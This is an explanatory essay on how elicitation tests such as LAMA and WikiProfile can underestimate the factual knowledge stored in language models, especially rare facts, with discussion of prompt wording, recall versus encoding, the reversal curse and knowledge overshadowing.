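# Whether elicitation tests miss rare or weakly linked associations in language-model knowledge

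## What elicitation tests measure and how they can miss knowledge

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called weights, which come to store a good deal of factual information. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can draw from its weights alone, without search, tools or supplied documents. Much of this knowledge consists of associations, which are learned links between two items, such as a band and the club where it first played.

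A model's weights contain no index of the facts in them, so researchers mostly have to question the model and infer from its answers which facts it has stored. Any procedure of this kind is an elicitation test. Such a test can miss a stored fact in two ways. In a coverage failure, the test includes no question about the fact. In a recall failure, the test includes such a question, but the model outputs something else. There are reasons to expect both failures to be most common for the long tail, the very many facts that each appear in few documents.

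### From probabilities to a verdict

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(w_i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The model therefore spreads probability over many possible answers to a question, and the tester usually sees only one.

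*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) reports some of these probability spreads for BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanked-out words. Asked to complete a sentence on where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT gave Rome and Florence about 17% each and Naples about 15%. The right answer is Florence, but Rome was ahead by a margin too small to show in the rounded figures, so under the test's rules BERT did not know the fact.

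Whether a test finds that a model knows a fact depends partly on how the tester scores its answers, so the same model can get different results under different rules. For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose that a model, when asked where they first played, gives probability 0.45 to the Haçienda, another Manchester club, and 0.25 to the Boardwalk (these numbers are invented). A tester who always takes the most likely answer will mark the fact as unknown every time. A tester who samples one answer from these probabilities will mark it as known one time in four. If the tester samples eight answers and requires more than half to be right, the model will pass about 3% of the time.

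### Encoding, recall and recognition

The Oasis example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations of a wrong answer. Either the fact is missing from the model's weights, or it is there and the question fails to bring it out. They work only from what models output, because the weights of most leading models are secret.

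A fact is *encoded* if it is stored in the weights, as shown by a test the model passes. Calderon and colleagues take the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut it off just before the answer, and let the model continue. For Oasis, the passage would be an encyclopedia paragraph on the band's early days that stops just before the name of the club. Because a chat model may continue the paragraph in some other sensible way, they also try a version that keeps the passage and ends it with a direct question. The model gets eight attempts at each version, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are right. The model has to answer immediately, without writing intermediate text, which makes it less likely to work out something it never stored.

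*Recall* means producing the stored fact without the helpful passage, as in answering "Where did Oasis play their first show?" *Recognition* means picking the right answer from a set of options, such as a list of four Manchester clubs. A model can succeed at some of the three tasks and fail at others. For example, it might finish the paragraph correctly and choose the Boardwalk from the list, but still answer the bare question with the Haçienda. The direction of the question can also matter, since a model may be able to name the club when given the band but not the band when given the club.

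"Knows" is a slipperier word. For Petroni and colleagues a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank in one sentence expressing it. Calderon and colleagues, whose benchmark WikiProfile puts ten questions to each fact, demand more. If $g(q)$ is the share of gradable answers to question $q$ that are right, their two criteria are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in \mathcal{Q}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

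where $\mathcal{E}_f$ holds the two passage tasks and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ holds four bare questions, two phrasings in each direction. One success is enough to show that a fact is in the weights somewhere, while a claim to know it ought to survive a change of wording. The asymmetry seems reasonable, but it means that "the model knows 60% of these facts" can describe quite different findings in two papers. The encoding criterion is also fallible. Calderon and colleagues allow that a fact may be in the weights and still escape both passage tasks.

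### The chain from storage to detection

A test detects that a model has the Boardwalk fact only if the model has encoded it, a question in the test asks for it, the model produces it, and the grader accepts the answer. The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

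| Step | Well-known fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| The model has encoded the fact | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| A question in the test asks for it | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| The model produces it when asked | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The grader accepts the answer | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| **The test detects the fact** | **0.52** | **0.03** |

In this example the model stores obscure facts almost as reliably as well-known ones, but the test detects only about one in forty of them. Most of that loss is a coverage failure. Even if the tester asked about every obscure fact, the detection rate would rise only to 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 51%. Concluding that the model lacks the other 49% would overstate the gap in its knowledge almost fivefold, since only 10% of the facts are missing.

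A single failed question is similarly weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Before asking, the chance that the model has a given obscure fact is 90%. If the model can answer correctly only when it has the fact, then by Bayes' rule the chance is still about 79% after one wrong answer.

Grading can miss knowledge when it compares strings. Among the examples that Petroni and colleagues printed, BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" where the key had "dog", and put an Australian politician in the "Labour" party where the key had "Labor". Both count as errors. Grading may be harmless with current methods, which use language models. Calderon and colleagues compared graders based on two different companies' models and found 98.2% agreement.

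Each factor in the product is at most one, so the product can't exceed the first factor. The share of facts a test detects is therefore a lower bound on the share the model has encoded, and may be far below it. Passing shows that the model could access the fact, but when the model fails, the result doesn't identify which step went wrong.

The argument holds only if right answers come from having the fact, and sometimes they don't. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model with no record of Oasis's first gig might still infer that it was at the Boardwalk, because Oasis is a Manchester band and the Boardwalk is a well-known Manchester club that put on new acts. Blind guessing earns 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) collects evidence that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in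 the wording. So a score is a lower bound on knowledge only after the tester has allowed for guessing.

### How researchers came to see scores as lower bounds

Most of this became clear between 2019 and 2021, in tests on models that are tiny by present standards. Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They took facts from existing collections, wrote one sentence template by hand for each type of relation ("[S] was born in [O]"), blanked out the object, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words to fill the blank. The larger of two BERT models ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in the largest collection, which had about 34,000 facts across 41 relations.

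BERT ranked the right word among its top ten in around 60% of cases and among its top hundred in 80%. A hundred words drawn at random from 21,000 would contain the right one only about once in 200 tries, so these results suggest that BERT may have knowledge its top guess doesn't show. The evidence is weaker than that comparison implies, because BERT's guesses were generally of the right kind, such as a city for a birthplace or a language for a native tongue, and a hundred guesses would cover a large share of the world's major languages.

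Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound. Some relations had better frames than the one they had written, and others had worse. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing when a user types "is-working-for", even though the entry exists.

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both halves of a known fact and used the connecting words as a new prompt. They also paraphrased existing prompts by machine-translating them into German and back. With up to 40 prompts per relation, they tried the best single prompt, weighted combinations of prompts, and a lenient score that counts a fact if any one prompt elicits it.

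| Share of LAMA facts right (41 relations) | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt found | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Best weighted combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Any prompt succeeds | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even though its weights stay the same. Jiang and colleagues tested BERT on DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. BERT ranked Intel above Microsoft after "DirectX is developed by", but ranked Microsoft first after "DirectX is created by". For religious affiliation, replacing "is affiliated with the … religion" with "who converted to" raised accuracy by 60 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned a fact from sentences quite different from the tester's prompt.

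The bottom row of the table can overstate what the model knows, because forty attempts give it many chances to be right by luck, especially where a few answers dominate. French was the answer for more than half of the people in the native-language relation, and a program that always named the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% overall. Jiang and colleagues therefore also averaged over distinct answers, so that French counted once however many people spoke it. By that measure, the best combination raised the smaller BERT's score only from 22.8% to 26.6%, compared with 31.1% to 39.6% on the ordinary count. The gain was smaller partly because they had tuned the combination to do well on the ordinary count, but the difference is still an early hint that a better prompt helps more with common answers than with uncommon ones.

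*How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reported that putting a few worked examples before the question drastically improved results. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), describes methods that optimise the prompt directly, some of which produce strings of numbers that correspond to no words. It concludes that estimates of a model's knowledge may vary significantly with the input. The extreme sensitivity to wording may have been a feature of small, early models. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between stiff, source-like phrasings and natural ones across 13 more recent models and found no significant difference. The lower-bound argument doesn't depend on wording, however, because it holds whenever anything can keep a model from giving an answer it has stored.

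### Availability bias in testers, and its analogue in models

Better prompts cannot reveal a fact that nobody thought to ask about. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a relevant habit of judgment: people often estimate how common something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. This works tolerably well because common things are usually easier to recall, but it misleads whenever something other than frequency makes an instance memorable.

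In one of their experiments, participants heard a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men; in others the sexes were swapped. One group wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another group of 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

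A tester who lists questions about Manchester bands will think of the ones that come easily, and may then treat the model's score on those as a measure of its knowledge of Manchester bands. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *GPTKB v1.5* that benchmarks built on pre-selected samples have this problem, because they assess only knowledge that the experimenters already anticipated. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) make the same criticism in *Beyond Questions*, citing Tversky and Kahneman. Instead of setting fixed questions, they prompt models to tell everything they know about a subject. When questions are drawn from a database, as in LAMA, the choice of individual facts no longer depends on the tester's memory, but it still depends on what people put in the database and on who picked the 41 relations.

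The term "availability" applies to models only by analogy. A model asked about an obscure band may name a famous club because that name has a high probability after almost any question about Manchester music. Youssef and colleagues report work that found a similar bias towards common tokens, and Jiang and colleagues noticed that BERT over-predicted the most common answer to a relation. The output resembles that of a person who blurts out the famous name. But Tversky and Kahneman were describing how people judge frequency by how easy recall feels, and none of these results shows a model doing anything similar.

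The two biases may well compound each other. The facts that come easily to a tester's mind are often ones that many people have written about, and those facts appear most often in a model's training data. If so, a test disproportionately leaves out facts that the model would have trouble producing, and the model's score on the questions asked will overstate its recall of the rest.

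## Rare facts that are stored but hard to recall

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that language models answer questions about rare facts much less accurately than questions about common ones. More recent tests suggest that the strongest models have stored most of the rarer facts in Wikipedia but often fail to produce them when asked. Researchers at first took the lower accuracy to mean that models had never learned the rare facts.

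### The early view that models lack rare facts

A fact's exposure is the number of training documents that state it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated exposure for two large sets of factual questions. They searched 2.1 terabytes of training text with software that recognises names of people, places and things, then counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The count is rough because a document can mention both without stating the fact. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

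Accuracy rose steeply with this count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when about ten documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were. Rare questions might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also looked at people who had answered with the background text in front of them. Those people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions probably weren't badly worded, though this doesn't show how hard they would be from memory.

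To test whether exposure causes the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice. They sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions from the second model's training data, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions that had had few, because the first model had done badly on those too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure matters for common facts, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

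Counting documents takes a lot of work, and outsiders can't do it when a model's training data is secret. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article on the question's subject as an easier proxy. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relation. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, got 35% of them right, against 25% for an open model with 20 billion parameters. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, the scores were 19% and 16%, so most of GPT-3's advantage was on popular subjects.

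Even 19% may overstate what GPT-3 could recall about obscure subjects, because some answers can be guessed. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and models asked for the colour of something tended to answer "red". For relations such as a subject's country, accuracy was high and barely varied with page views, as would be expected if the models were guessing.

The two groups disagreed about whether bigger models would help. Mallen and colleagues expected little improvement in the long tail. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents did rise with size, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. They estimated that competitive accuracy would require an impractically large model, giving a figure of a quadrillion parameters in their introduction and more than a quintillion in a later section. These figures differ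 by a factor of at least a thousand, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

Both groups described their results in terms of what models learn or memorise, but their tests measured only recall and couldn't distinguish facts the models hadn't stored from facts they had stored but failed to recall.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and exposure in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each reference got a score between 0 and 1 that depended on whether its details matched a real publication and whether the publication was relevant. The main analysis covers 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, all of them "dense" models,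 which use every parameter for every token. It has 384 data points, one for each model on each topic, based on 3,661 references. The best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the coefficients) and $S$ is the number of publications on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Putting the two extreme topics into the formula gives these predictions:

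| Model size | Rural dropout prevention (32 publications) | Climate change (1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |

By these coefficients, making a model ten times larger raises predicted quality as much as multiplying the number of publications on a topic by about 1,650. As models grow, they should therefore slowly become able to handle many rarer topics. Smith and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.90 on rural dropout prevention would require about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, which is still about twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model they tested whose size is public.

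The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of publications adds 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are less precise than reported, because the 384 data points come from only 16 models and 24 topics.

A bigger problem with $S$ is that topics with more publications also have more acceptable answers. On a topic with a million publications, any ten of them would be correct, but on a topic with only 32, ten correct answers would be nearly a third of everything ever written. Some of the apparent effect of exposure may therefore come from the number of acceptable answers, and Smith and colleagues can't separate the two. Their second piece of evidence avoids most of this problem. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for a Llama model with 8 billion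 parameters and 806 for one with 405 billion. Larger models could recall less-cited papers, as one would expect if each paper's own exposure matters.

The first author co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. His four co-authors compared its ratings with those of human raters, and 94.4% matched. The service never accepted a fabricated reference, and in all 17 disagreements it failed to confirm a real paper. If the service misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, the formula will somewhat exaggerate the effect of exposure.

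Smith and colleagues based the shape of the formula on an idea about how models store facts. A model has to store more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so their representations overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector that represents fact $i$, retrieving that fact gives

$$r_i = \underbrace{\langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_i \rangle}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle}_{\text{interference}}$$

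In $N$ dimensions, two random unit vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a larger model has less interference between facts. More exposure to a fact strengthens its signal, and the model recalls the fact when the signal is stronger than the interference. A rare fact could leave a trace in the weights that is too faint for an ordinary question to retrieve. But the formula describes only what models output, and it would fit equally well if rare facts had left no trace. Smith and colleagues present the idea as motivation rather than proof.

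*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes several other reasons a model may fail to produce a rare fact. During training, a rare fact changes the weights only occasionally, and later changes from more common material can overwrite it. Further training to make a model helpful and safe can teach it to hedge on obscure questions. When the model generates an answer, common settings discard unlikely tokens, which may include the right answer. Overwriting destroys the fact, but hedging and discarding tokens leave it stored, so a test must measure storage separately from recall to distinguish these cases.

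### What WikiProfile found

WikiProfile, the benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions give a passage that stops just before Paterson's name. Four more have no passage, and two of these ask for the bassist and two for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

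Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions. Calderon and colleagues then used it with web search to discard questions that had more than one right answer. They also manually checked 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

Thirteen models each answered every question eight times immediately and eight times in reasoning mode, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. This produced about 4.5 million answers. To pass a question, a model again has to get more than half of its gradable answers right.

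For each model, every fact falls into one of five profiles. In *direct recall*, the model has encoded the fact and gets it right without reasoning. In *recall with reasoning*, it has encoded the fact but gets it right only in reasoning mode. In a *recall failure*, it has encoded the fact but doesn't get it right in either mode. In an *encoding failure*, it hasn't encoded the fact and doesn't get it right in either mode. In *inference without encoding*, it fails to complete the fact from the passage but gets it right in reasoning mode, perhaps by working it out from other facts. Gemini and Gemma are Google models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's. The last number in each Gemma name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

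| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
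| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 28.1% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 35.3% | 0.9% |
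| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, though, Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and the figure for GPT-5 was 34%. Reasoning mode recovered more than half of these in both models. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning, compared with 5–20% of the facts that it hadn't encoded. That difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

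From the smallest to the largest of the four Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored many more facts but couldn't recall all of the additional ones. This may reconcile WikiProfile with the earlier studies. Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues tested older models, which may have lacked most of the rare facts they got wrong. The strongest current models also get rare facts wrong, but far fewer of their errors occur because the fact isn't stored.

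Hedging explains little of what WikiProfile counts as recall failure. The scoring excludes noncommittal answers, and fewer than 5% of answers were ungradable for this or any other reason. When a model fails to recall a fact, it usually gives a wrong answer. Discarding unlikely tokens can't be the main cause either, since an answer unlikely enough to be discarded would almost never have come up in more than half of the attempts even if it had been kept.

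### The gap between rare and popular facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the fifth of articles with the fewest page views, with popular facts, taken from the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had failed to encode many of the rare facts.

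Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and recalled 63.3% of those, so it would get about 60% right on a test of recall alone. The tester might conclude that the model lacked the other 40%, although it had failed to encode only 5.5% of the facts.

In eight of the 13 models, reasoning improved recall of rare facts more than recall of popular ones, narrowing the gap between them. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular facts, which reduced the gap from 21 points to about 12.5. The five models in which the gap did not narrow were GPT-4.1 mini and the four Gemma models. None of these had special training in reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues had only prompted them to reason step by step.

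### The reversal curse

The direction of a question also affects recall. According to Calderon and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues documented the "reversal curse" in 2024, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" One common explanation is that models learn to predict text from left to right. An article that names the band Love and Money and then its bassist, Bobby Paterson, trains the model to recall Paterson from the band's name, but not the reverse.

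WikiProfile shows the same pattern. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. Reasoning mode reduced the difference for GPT-5 from 9 points to 2.

The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from bassist to band should fail in both formats. They conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

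That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The multiple-choice question about which band Bobby Paterson formed lists Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as options. A model could check each name for a link to Paterson, which requires only the link from band to bassist. Friends Again is also easy to rule out, because the question mentions former members of that band. The result shows that the weights contain some link between Paterson and the band he formed, but not whether that link runs from Paterson to the band, as the question requires.

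This may not matter much to someone testing a model. Either way, a multiple-choice question can detect a fact that an open question in the reverse direction would miss, as long as the tester knows the fact well enough to include it as an option.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on either passage task, which tends to shrink the difference between rare and popular facts. They count a fact as known only if the model succeeds on all four bare questions, which tends to enlarge that difference.

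The following table illustrates how strong this effect could be. It gives the pass rate on each task or question, calculated from Gemini 3 Pro's reported rates on the assumption that passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. These calculated rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded (passes either task), as reported | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
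| Implied rate on each task, if independent | 92.9% | 76.5% | 16.4 |
| Recalled (passes all four questions), as reported | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Implied rate on each question, if independent | 95.9% | 89.2% | 6.7 |

If the assumption held, pass rates of about 96% and 89% on single questions would be enough to produce the reported recall gap. The comparison would also reverse, because rarity would reduce performance more on a single encoding task than on a single bare question.

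The assumption can't be entirely right, because a model that passes a question in one wording is surely more likely to pass it in another. GPT-5's results on direct and reverse questions allow a partial check. If the two results were independent, GPT-5 would pass both for 0.829 × 0.74, or 61%, of the facts it had encoded. If it passed the direct questions for every fact on which it passed the reverse ones, the figure would be 74%. The actual figure, from the table of profiles, is about 65% (61.6 ÷ 95.3), so the two results are closer to independent than one might expect.

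There is less evidence on whether the two wordings give the same results. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, but they compared overall pass rates, and a model could have the same pass rate on both wordings while answering somewhat different facts correctly. If instead the wordings always give the same result and the directions are independent, the four questions amount to two. Gemini 3 Pro's implied pass rates in each direction are then 92% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, a gap of 12 points rather than 21.

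Rare facts seem harder to recall even when a model has encoded them, but an ordinary question probably shows a smaller gap than the headline figures. The claim that rarity harms recall much more than encoding is less certain, and publishing pass rates for each task separately would do much to settle it. Calderon and colleagues varied the pass mark and found that the strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts when every gradable answer to one of the encoding tasks had to be right. The high encoding rates are therefore unlikely to come from lucky samples, but the contrast between "either" and "all four" remains.

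The strict rule also understates what a test can detect, since a tester looking for a fact needs only one question to succeed. The same figures imply that GPT-5 reliably answered in at least one direction for about 92% of the facts it had encoded (82.9 + 74 − 64.6). When the question is reversed, it can produce many of the facts that it "can't recall" without reasoning.

### Guessing from the passage

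The encoding tasks supply about 100 words of text, and a capable model may sometimes be able to infer the missing name from it without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this through their instructions for selecting facts. These reject, for example, a sentence that says an airline is based in Johannesburg and leaves the reader to fill in South Africa. But they also accept a passage about an American novelist who had already won a National Book Award and was "a finalist for the 2003", with the prize's name missing. The answer is the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction, which someone who knew about American literary prizes might well guess without having heard of the novelist.

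Passages that make the answer easy to infer can't be very common, since Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the facts even with the passage. But a much stronger model would be better at inference, so this result limits the problem without ruling it out. A direct check would use similar passages about events after a model's training data ends, where every right answer must come from inference.

Guessing from the passage would have to be very successful to overturn the main result. If a model has stored a share $e$ of the facts and can infer a share $g$ of the rest from the passage, its measured encoding rate is $e + (1-e)g$. For Gemini 3 Pro's rare facts, that rate is 0.945. Even if the model could infer half of the rare facts it hadn't stored, it would still have stored 89% of all the rare facts.

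### How rare the rare facts are

An article's page views are only loosely related to how many training documents state a particular fact in it, because a popular article can contain obscure details. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning a question's subject predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A subject's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how often the rarest associations appear in training data.

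The proxy is probably good enough for a broad comparison. When Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five bodies of training text, they got very similar rankings of questions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Researchers can therefore use exposure in one large collection as a good guide to exposure in another, even if the second is secret. Calderon and colleagues expect that a more direct measure would show even stronger effects of rarity, which is plausible because random errors in sorting facts into rare and popular would blur the difference between them.

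The more serious limitation is that all the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia in training data, and opening paragraphs tend to contain the more important information. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile are prominent compared with something that appears once in a technical manual or an old forum post. A model may have encoded 94.5% of these rare Wikipedia facts but very few of the more obscure ones. Extending the test to obscure facts would be difficult, because the encoding tasks require the passage from which the model learned the fact. For most obscure facts, nobody outside the developer knows which passage that was or whether the training data included it.

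## Competing accounts and indirect links between facts

How easily a model recalls a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data and on the related facts it has learned. An association can be weak because a stronger one competes with it as an answer to the same question. A model trained on far more text about the Haçienda than about the Boardwalk may name the Haçienda as the place where Oasis first played. An association can also be weak because it runs through a third item. A model may have stored that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he married Yoko Ono, but have no direct link from the song to her.

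### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied competition by building it into training data. They use "overshadowing" to describe a model answering a question about a rarer fact with the answer to a similar, more common one. In one of their examples, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". The words "North Korea" made the country's leader a more likely answer, and the word "singer" had too little effect to prevent the mistake.

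To measure this, they set up two groups of statements that share some words $X$. The common group has $m$ statements, marked by distinguishing words $x_a$ and ending in the answer $Y_a$. The rare group has $n$ statements, marked by $x_b$ and ending in $Y_b$. The relative hallucination rate is

$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}$$

which divides the probability of the common answer where it is wrong by its probability where it is right. Suppose a model names the Haçienda 80% of the time for bands that did start there and 40% of the time for Oasis. Then $R$ is 0.5.

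Zhang and colleagues varied three things. The first was the popularity ratio $P = m/n$, from 2 to 100. The second was the length ratio $L$, the length of the shared and distinguishing words together divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. ("A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, of which only "singer" distinguishes the question, so $L = 7$.) The third was the model's size $S$, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens, so that no outside knowledge could interfere, and fitted

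$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

where the Greek letters and the quantities with subscript $c$ are constants. By the first formula, raising the popularity ratio from 2 to 20 adds as much to $R$ as raising it from 5 to 50. The lines can't continue forever, because a probability can't exceed one, so "law" is a strong word for a fit over this range.

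They then fine-tuned existing models by training them further on a small set of invented facts in English, such as five events that took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The formulas fitted on random tokens predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. The dataset sizes imply that the rarer answer always had exactly one statement, while the more common one had between two and 100. Since exposure to the rare fact stayed the same, rarity alone can't explain why errors rose. This is the best evidence that competition has an effect of its own, though it comes from small artificial datasets.

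An overshadowed fact may still be in the weights. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that hides part of the question, sees which answers the model favours without it, and marks those answers down. For each plausible answer $y$ it computes

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question with words hidden})$$

Take the invented probabilities used earlier for Oasis, 0.45 for the Haçienda and 0.25 for the Boardwalk. If hiding the band's name changes these to 0.60 and 0.02, the name has made the Haçienda slightly less likely and the Boardwalk more than twelve times as likely, so the method picks the Boardwalk. On the invented facts about when events happened, it raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters from 41.4% to 65.0%. On random tokens, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 46.8%. The weights didn't change, so the model must have stored many of the answers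 it had been getting wrong. (The method also improved scores on two public benchmarks, but those put the required answer in the prompt and therefore don't test parametric knowledge.)

### When the wrong answer is more famous

The evidence is against the idea that models simply prefer famous answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions with two scientists as candidate answers and scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions on which models hallucinated, depending on the model and its settings. These figures imply that models hallucinated between 16% and 49% less often when the wrong candidate was more famous.

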